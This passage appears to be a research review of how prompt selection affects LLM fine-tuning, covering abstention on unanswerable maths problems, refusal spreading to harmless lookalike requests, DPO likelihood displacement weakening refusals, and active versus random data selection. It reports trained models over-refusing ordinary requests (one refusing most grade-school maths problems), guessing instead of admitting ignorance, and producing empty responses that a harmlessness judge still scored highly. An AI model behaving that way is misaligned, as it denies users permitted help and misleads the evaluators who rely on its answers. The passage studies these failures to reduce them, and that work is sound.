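The clearest experiment on leaving out a type of prompt concerns unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with verifiable rewards on 40,007 competition mathematics problems, all solvable. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Afterwards, the models rarely abstained when a problem had no answer. On UMWP, a human-labelled test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

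The reward encouraged guessing over admitting ignorance. A correct answer received 1 and everything else received 0, including an honest "I don't know". If a model has any chance $p$ of guessing right, its average reward is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining.

Shi and colleagues then replaced part of the training data with unanswerable variants of the same problems. The model o3-mini wrote these variants by deleting a necessary fact, making a condition vague or contradictory, or removing the question. On them, the model being trained earned the reward of 1 only if it abstained. Every prompt, solvable or not, included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. SUM is the researchers' own test of 246 unanswerable problems, and SelfAware is a test of unanswerable factual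 questions.

| Model | Abstains on SUM | Abstains on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

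For the three larger models, replacing a tenth of the data restored most of the missing behaviour, or more than was missing. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics. Most losses of accuracy were small, but the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC23, a school competition. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so 10 points are four problems, though Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs to reduce the noise.

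They also replaced 1%, 30% and 50% of the data with unanswerable problems. At 1%, or about 400 problems, none of the models abstained much more than when trained without unanswerable problems. At 30%, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finally learned to abstain, reaching about 90% on average across the three tests, with no clear loss of accuracy. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%.

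These losses make sense given the reward. If a model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it had an answer, answering earns $(1-u)p$ and abstaining earns $u$. It should abstain when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

If the model would solve a problem 90% of the time, abstaining earns more only when the model puts the chance that the problem is unanswerable above 47%. If it would solve the problem 20% of the time, the threshold is only 17%, so abstention spreads first to hard but solvable problems. If half the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, abstaining on everything earns more than answering everything.

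Some problems were also mislabelled as unanswerable. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of 300 by hand and found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes hadn't worked, for instance because the problem was still solvable. Training rewarded "I don't know" on those problems too.

They interpret the gains on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the tests don't settle this. They used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that abstained on every factual question would have got a perfect score. Their tests with answerable questions were all mathematical or scientific and would not have caught this.

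This experiment covers unanswerable questions, not harmful ones, and the unanswerable problems were left out by design rather than removed by a score. But a spread-based filter would probably have removed most of them. If a model abstains on 2% of its attempts, only 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain both abstentions and answers. At that rate, filtering the data once before training would have discarded about 85% of the examples that turned out to restore abstention.

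### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers can also encourage abstention without unanswerable problems, by making a wrong answer cost more than no answer. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The starting model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so a penalty of about 2.3 for wrong answers would give answering and abstaining the same average reward. With the penalty set to a quarter or four fifths of that value, the trained model abstained on 1 to 3% of new problems, about the same as before training. It still answered most of the problems that the starting model had solved too rarely to justify an attempt.

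At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering earns more reward on average than abstaining when accuracy is above 75%. The model's accuracy passed that level within 40 steps, and it kept answering. It abstained on 11% of the problems that it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained even on problems that it had always solved. Abstention therefore depended less on the model's accuracy on each problem than on whether it became more accurate before it learned to abstain. Once the model always abstains, a filter based on reward spread can't help, because all eight attempts earn the same reward.

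*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and adjusts the reward for abstaining, $r_{\text{abs}}$. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $(1+r_{\text{abs}})/2$. If the reward for abstaining is 0.2, this threshold is 60%.

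*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses both solvable and unanswerable problems, and penalises a refusal to answer a solvable one. On an unanswerable problem, it gives part of the reward for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what information is missing. Eight abstentions can therefore earn different rewards if some of the explanations are wrong, so a problem on which the model always abstains can still show reward spread and be selected.

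### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training on refusals also changes behaviour on prompts that aren't in the data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured this by applying supervised fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Both models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together throughout training.

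The researchers traced this to the overlap between the gradients of harmful prompts and those of harmless prompts that resemble them. The overlap was high and stayed nearly constant during training, so ordinary fine-tuning didn't teach the model to treat the two differently. Early and midway through training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B even gave about a 10% probability to refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form.

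Adding 250 harmless lookalikes to the fine-tuning data helped one model and not the others. The researchers got better results by using the lookalikes in an extra stage before safety training, which pushed the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. The table shows results on OR-Bench, a large set of lookalikes not used in training:

| Model | Answers lookalikes: refusals only | Lookalikes added | Extra stage | Safe on harmful prompts: refusals only | Lookalikes added | Extra stage |
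|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The extra stage slightly reduced the models' accuracy on several knowledge tests, and a judging model rated the two larger models' responses somewhat lower than before.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute the spread to the wording of the training prompts. A request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials contains harmless parts, such as "create a video" and "Can you help me". When the model learns to refuse the whole request, it also learns to associate these parts with refusal. Xue and colleagues call them refusal triggers.

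To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training prompts and keep the rest. They then reworded the results to be less and less like the originals. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 that others had modified to refuse very little refused these harmless prompts, before and after supervised fine-tuning:

| Harmless test prompts | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Harmless data given 80% of the weight |
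|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Less specific | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals became less common as the prompts moved away from the training data, as the explanation predicts. The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer harmless prompts built from the triggers. For the same Llama model, 248 such prompts worked much better than about 22,000 generic instructions. Refusals of GSM8K problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, and refusals of hard lookalikes fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. But compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

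A model that refuses 96% of grade-school mathematics problems has had unusually heavy refusal training, so the gain would probably be smaller for other models. Even after the remedy, the model refused difficult harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones far more often than the original model, which refused 16.8% of them. Still, the result suggests that the choice of harmless prompts in the data matters more than their number. A random sample of everyday requests would contain few that resemble harmful ones.

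*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found the same kind of trade-off in two models trained to refuse certain political requests. Adding verified harmless counterparts reduced over-refusal near the boundary by 48 and 53 percentage points, while correct refusals fell by 3 and 4 points. Results on XSTest and on general harmfulness changed little, so harmless counterparts for one category seem to have little effect on the others.

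The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is a problem, and on both together. Training on explanations alone produced the fewest false refusals for every number of safety examples tested, from 256 to 2,048. This is presumably because a stock refusal fits any prompt, so a model can more easily misapply it to a harmless one.

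To first order, if a training step on refusing a harmful prompt makes the model more likely to refuse a lookalike, then an equally large step on answering the lookalike makes it more likely to answer the harmful prompt. A spread-based selector keeps the lookalikes that the model sometimes refuses and drops the harmful prompts that it always refuses. It therefore trains the model to answer the lookalikes without the examples that would maintain its refusals of harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues and *Safety for Whom?* measured losses even with harmful prompts still in the training data. Neither experiment tested how much larger the losses would be without those prompts.

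### When training on refusals lowers refusal

Putting harmful prompts back into the training set can backfire in DPO. The DPO loss depends on the preferred and rejected responses only through the gap between their log-probabilities, so training can reduce the loss while both become less likely. For example, if the preferred response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the rejected one's from 0.4 to 0.02, the ratio between them improves from 1.25 to 10, but the probability of all other responses rises from 0.1 to 0.78. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmful if the other responses mean the opposite of the preferred one, but not if they are just as good.

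It tends to be harmful when the two responses are similar. Consider one-word responses, with a vector $W_z$ for each word $z$. If training changes only the model's internal representation of the prompt, a small step changes the logit of $z$, its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, by an amount proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

Suppose one number is enough to describe each word: 1 for "No", 1.5 for the more emphatic "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" subtracts the number for "Never" from the number for "No", which gives −0.5. Each word's logit then changes by its own number times −0.5, so "No" falls by 0.5, "Never" falls by 0.75 and "Yes" rises by 0.5. The refusal that the two responses share cancels out in the subtraction, and the update depends only on how they differ.

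Real models behave this way. Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

They then tried to make two models refuse more harmful requests. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and broke ties with a reward model. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on held-out prompts.

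To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal representations across the tokens of each response. If $a$ is the sum for the preferred response and $b$ the sum for the rejected one, their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle a, b\rangle - \|a\|^2.$$

On general preference data, training on pairs with higher scores made the preferred responses less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict which would happen. In the refusal experiment, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers had the highest length-adjusted scores. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

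Leaving out uninformative prompts protects the model in this case. A filter that drops every harmful prompt the policy refuses twice also drops the pairs of refusals that cause the damage. Yang and colleagues' rule of choosing pairs with small margins might instead favour those pairs. A quota of harmful prompts, filled with pairs of the policy's own responses, would consist largely of such pairs and could weaken the refusals it was meant to protect. Developers can avoid this by choosing the responses as well as the prompts. Displacement didn't occur when Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled responses from a range of models.

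Changing the loss also helps. Adding a supervised term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline, though it didn't test whether the decline would have appeared without the term. The modified loss in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reduced the probability of preferred responses less than DPO did. Razin and colleagues tested refusals on two fairly small models and don't claim that displacement is always harmful. Many developers use DPO successfully.

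### How much safety data is enough?

Early results suggested that a small proportion of safety examples can make a model much less harmful. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses. Without the safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2 to 5% of the data. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed.

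With 2,000 examples, or 9% of the data, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The training set contained no such prompts to counteract this. Coverage mattered as well as quantity. Models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests phrased as instructions.

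Later work confirms that adding safety data usually increases over-refusal. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on GSM8K and found that over-refusal generally rose as safety improved. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples greatly reduced harmful compliance, but adding more sometimes increased it again. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to examples that covered too narrow a range of risks. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) varied the numbers of safety and over-refusal examples separately and found the best balance at 1,200 of each.

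These numbers come from supervised fine-tuning, where examples keep contributing a gradient after the model has learned them. The same number of prompts may have less effect in reinforcement learning, which may be one reason why a few hundred examples were enough for Bianchi and colleagues, while about 400 unanswerable problems had little effect on Shi and colleagues' models. But the two experiments also taught different behaviours and used different models and training set sizes.

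### Rewards that penalise both errors

In reinforcement learning, developers can build both errors into the reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, label each training prompt as harmful or harmless and check automatically whether the final answer is a refusal. A refusal earns $+r_a$ on a harmful prompt and $-r_a$ on a harmless one. Answers to harmless prompts can earn a further reward if a reward model scores them above the average for that prompt. Without this bonus, a model that thinks a prompt is harmful with probability $q$ gains

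$$q\,r_a - (1-q)\,r_a = (2q-1)\,r_a$$

on average by refusing, so it should refuse when $q$ is above one half. Developers who consider harmful compliance worse can change the balance. If a correct refusal earns nine times as much as an over-refusal costs, the model should refuse whenever $q$ is above 10%.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with PPO for fewer than 200 steps. They compared them with models trained simply to refuse harmful prompts, using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and the harmless lookalikes in CoCoNot:

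| Model | Complies with harmful requests: original | Refusal training | Paired reward | Answers lookalikes: original | Refusal training | Paired reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 88.9% | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 88.9% | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.1% |

The paired reward did at least as well as refusal training on harmful requests and much better on harmless lookalikes. The two smaller models improved on both, but the 7-billion-parameter model still answered fewer lookalikes than before training. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also train on harmful and harmless prompts together, to keep the model from falling back on strict refusals.

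*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to safety training. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained with GRPO and several rewards for safe reasoning and safe answers. Adding the harmless prompts, with a reward for recognising them as harmless and answering helpfully, reduced the average false refusal rate over three tests from 47.7% to 22.3%. One of the tests came from the same collection as the added prompts, but false refusals also fell from 42% to 10% on XSTest. Unsafe responses rose from 1.0% to 4.0%. Before any safety training, the model had falsely refused only 4.7% of harmless prompts, but about half of its responses to harmful ones were unsafe.

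Sun and colleagues also selected their safety prompts by difficulty. They discarded those that the model already handled well after a short supervised warm-up and favoured moderately difficult ones. Training on randomly sampled prompts failed to converge. The warmed-up model still gave unsafe responses to more than 40% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, so many harmful prompts were informative and the selection rule kept them. If a model already refused 99.9% of harmful requests, the same rule would discard nearly all of them, so the worry about dropping well-handled safety prompts would still apply.

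Their reward also depended on how well the model explained the danger and whether it offered constructive advice. Eight correct refusals could therefore earn different rewards, so a prompt could remain informative after the model had learned to refuse it. Hong and colleagues similarly used problems that a model always solved to teach it brevity. To keep safety prompts from being filtered out as uninformative, developers can reward the quality of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse, if the judge can reliably tell a good refusal from a poor one.

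## Does informative selection beat random sampling?

Neglecting some prompts might be acceptable if selection made models much better overall or much cheaper to train. The fair comparison is with a random sample of the same size, which also saves labels and computation but keeps most groups of prompts near their share of the pool. In some experiments, choosing which responses to compare has produced large gains over random sampling. Choosing prompts by uncertainty or difficulty has produced smaller and less consistent gains, and several experiments found none.

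### Active selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which combines the policy's entropy with the predicted reward margin. The paper trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses throughout training. Each run used 10,000 examples from one of three sources: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, its helpfulness part, or UltraFeedback, a general set of instructions with responses scored by a language model.

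The judges that supplied the labels were DeBERTa (a weak reward model), Skywork (a strong one), Beaver (one specialised in safety) and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before DPO. They also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and ran every setting three times. The table gives six of their 27 settings, with changes in accuracy in percentage points:

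| Data and judge | Model | Win rate: random | Active | Accuracy change: random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 ± 0.68 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |
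| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

Random sampling had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 settings and active selection in 10. In six of those ten, the models trained on random samples had lost more than nine points of benchmark accuracy on average, which suggests that some runs had failed. In the other four, active selection led by at most two points. With the GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback, active selection hardly improved the model (win rates of 49.0% to 51.6%), while random sampling reached 53.4% to 58.1%.

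Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge is the setting that most favors active selection. Random sampling lost an average of 9.55 points of accuracy there, but the standard deviation of 15.90 is consistent with two runs barely changing and the third losing about 28 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in such fragile settings. However, active selection failed in the same way with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, where random sampling didn't. Random sampling had average losses above nine points in six settings, and active selection had them in three. If each of these losses reflects one failed run, random sampling failed in six of 81 runs and active selection in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

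A high win rate didn't guarantee a good model. With DeBERTa as the harmlessness judge, random sampling gave Qwen3-1.7B a win rate of 97.9%, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. In an example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response is harmless, so a harmlessness judge may well score it higher.

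It is unclear whether active selection dropped any prompts in these experiments. Oh and colleagues describe keeping the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest margin. But their printed algorithm draws prompts at random and takes the same number of pairs from each, and they write that they varied only the judge and the strategy for selecting pairs. If they ran the algorithm as printed, both arms trained on similar prompts, so the experiment compares ways of choosing pairs and can't show the effects of neglecting prompts.

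Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random sampling. How much this matters depends on the price of labels. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, less than a single human label at Lambert's prices. But labels from a reward model cost almost nothing, so the extra time is then worthwhile only if it produces a better model.

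### Choosing responses instead of prompts

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report much larger gains, but they keep every prompt and select only the responses. Thirty open-weight models answer each prompt. A set of small reward models then estimates each response's score $r$ and the uncertainty $u$ of that estimate, and a selection rule picks two responses for a judging model to compare. One of their two new rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest value of

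$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + c\,(u_1 + u_2),$$

where the constant $c$ sets how much uncertainty counts. The rule therefore looks for two responses that might plausibly be very different in quality. The other, DRTS, draws random plausible scores from the same estimates and pairs a response that scores highest with one that scores lowest.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset, and separately trained reward models. The tests included TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval 2, in which a judging model compares answers to 805 general requests with another model's answers. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The last column is for the reward models:

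| How the pair is chosen | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain ranking (InfoMax) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two promising responses (DTS) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
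| A 32B model against a 0.6B model | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection in mean score comes from AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also beat random selection on the other three tests.

InfoMax, the rule closest to the usual idea of informativeness, did worse than random selection for DPO. The best rule for DPO always treated the large model's response as better than the small model's, without estimating uncertainty or using labels. The benefit for DPO therefore seems to come from clear differences in quality between responses. But this rule worked poorly for training reward models, probably because it always compares the same two models.

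None of this requires leaving prompts out, and Melikidze and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work. Their approach might help with refusals. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs in which both responses are refusals can make a model less likely to refuse. With thirty models responding, there is a better chance that at least one complies, which would give a pair that contrasts refusal with compliance. This is a guess, because none of the four tests of the policy measures refusals.

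### Selecting labelled pairs by reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select from pairs that already have labels. This saves training time but no annotation. They take a model that has been through DPO, compute its implicit reward for both responses, and rank the pairs by

$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l).$$

They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed gaps and train a different model on them. The gap is negative when the selecting model prefers the rejected response, so those pairs are selected first. Training on these pairs helps if the selecting model is wrong, but does harm if the label is wrong.

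They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The results for safety and reasoning differ so much that an average would be misleading:

| Dataset | Safety: selected 10% | Random 10% | All data | Reasoning: selected 10% | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
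| Skywork | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.1% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 82.2% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

On safety, the selected pairs beat both the random sample and the full dataset every time. They also beat the random sample on both chat categories in all four datasets, but did worse than it on reasoning in three of the four. The 22-point drop on Skywork comes mostly from using less data, since the random sample lost 20 points too.

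So selection by difficulty doesn't always weaken safety. These datasets contained safety comparisons that were hard for the selecting model, and the rule kept enough of them. However, the test measures how a reward model rates given responses. A policy trained on the same pairs might still refuse less often.

The safety gain also depended on how much data Qi and colleagues kept. On SHP, cutting the selected share from 10% to 5% lowered safety accuracy from 80.6% to 61.8%, by far the largest drop in any category. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, while 10% of UltraFeedback is only about 6,000 and gave 76.3% safety accuracy. Perhaps many of the highest-ranked pairs are wrongly labelled. A random 5% sample would help to settle this, but they don't report one.

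Policies trained with DPO on the selected pairs beat those trained on randomly selected pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for judges' preference for long answers. With 805 questions, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so no single gain is convincing, although all four are positive. Part of the benefit for reward models may also come from response length. On Skywork, keeping the 10% of pairs with the longest responses produced about a quarter of the improvement over random selection. Selecting and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on everything.

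### Are harder prompts more useful?

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose whole prompts. Their score is the variance, over pairs of the policy's responses, of the probability that one beats the other:

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\big].$$

"On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization" proves that the size of the average DPO gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$, where PVar is the variance in the model's preferences between pairs of responses to that prompt. This bound is loose, because reducing the variance a thousandfold lowers it only tenfold. It also doesn't show that high-variance prompts have large or useful gradients. In the paper's experiments, though, training on high-variance prompts beat training on random or low-variance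 ones on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On the UltraFeedback dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance beat training on all of them.

In the paper's example, "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the responses are all much alike. A request for help hacking a computer scores high, but only while the policy still complies in some responses and refuses in others.

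*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* by Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) reports that training on difficult prompts can work less well than training on easier ones. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled ten responses and counted the prompt as difficult if a reward model gave the responses a low average score. They then built DPO pairs from the best and worst of five responses. Training Tulu-3-8B-SFT on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 29.5% for the same number of prompts from the rest. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 26.0% and 28.6%. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were almost the same, at 34.3% and 34.8%.

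Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts worked best for the two weaker models. Tulu scored 38.9%, compared with 34.4% when trained on all the prompts and 33.5% when trained on a random 30%. On Arena-Hard, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.1% for the random sample. Xiao and colleagues tried to make the hard prompts useful by presenting them last, sampling more responses to each, and taking better responses from a 70-billion-parameter model, but none of these methods improved on ordinary training.

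These results may be consistent with Meta's practice of removing easy data, because "easy" means something different here. Before this training, Tulu won only 18% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, so it had probably not mastered many of its easiest prompts. Its best and worst responses to a prompt could still differ in quality even when the average reward was high.

An average reward is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't determine whether one prompt's scores should be higher than another's. The ranking agreed with GPT-4o's judgement of difficulty in more than 85% of a sample, so it isn't arbitrary. Still, a rule that keeps the top 30% could discard an entire subject that the reward model scores low, and two tests of general quality might not reveal the loss.

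### Mixed outcomes under a preregistered test

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested the filter for mixed outcomes on synthetic counting problems with verifiable rewards, and registered the hypotheses before training. The mixed training set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems, graded by how often Qwen3-4B-Base solved them in eight attempts. The curated set kept the 73 problems with at least one success and one failure, which removed seven easy problems and 20 hard ones. A third set had 100 easy problems.

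Chaudhry trained the model on each set with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers once from the starting model and trains on the correct ones:

| Training problems | GRPO: all test problems | GRPO: hard test problems | Rejection sampling: all test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 29.0% | 67.3% |
| Easy | 74.3% | 40.7% | 65.9% |
| Mixed | 78.8% | 58.0% | 69.6% |
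| Curated | 77.8% | 52.7% | 66.9% |

Curation helped neither method. Under GRPO, the curated set did one point worse than the mixed set, well within the uncertainty. Under rejection sampling, it did 2.7 points worse, contrary to the registered prediction. Mixed problems beat easy ones by 3.7 points under rejection sampling, which met the registered criterion. They also beat easy ones by 4.4 points under GRPO, but this result did not meet the criterion because the runs on easy problems varied widely and the difference reversed on longer problems, where many answers hit the token limit.

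GRPO gets no reward gradient from a prompt whose sampled responses all receive the same reward, so removing such prompts in advance adds little. A filter applied only once also becomes outdated. On the mixed problems, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from under 30% to between 61% and 70% during training. The filter also discarded problems that the model could sometimes solve. Given 192 attempts at each of the 100 mixed problems, the starting model solved all but five at least once, so it could solve at least 15 of the 20 hard problems that were discarded.

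All the trained models solved 92% to 97% of the easy test problems, but every training set contained easy problems, so the experiment doesn't test what happens without them. It covers one task, one model and three runs per setting.

Such filters may mainly save computation. *ThinkPrior* estimates difficulty with an outside model before the policy generates anything. Combined with *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, it needed 10.6% fewer responses for the same number of updates and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500.

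### Difficulty or coverage?

Random sampling may be hard to beat because it represents the whole pool. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) makes this argument for supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels. The study adapted five difficulty scores to language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using measures such as the model's perplexity on an answer or how much its confidence varies during training. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection was consistently competitive with selecting by these scores and often better.

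To measure coverage, they grouped the examples into clusters by the model's internal representations. If $P$ is the distribution of the full data over the clusters, $Q$ that of the selected subset and $M = (P+Q)/2$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M).$$

The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the full data. Random selection always had the lowest divergence, and lower divergence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. But these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. A larger subset represents the data better and would usually give higher accuracy regardless, so the correlations are weaker evidence for coverage than they appear. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

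The measure is also insensitive to small strata. If two clusters are equally common in the full data and the subset splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.10. If the subset omits a stratum that makes up 2% of the data, the divergence is only 0.007. A selector could therefore drop every harmful request and still appear to have excellent coverage.

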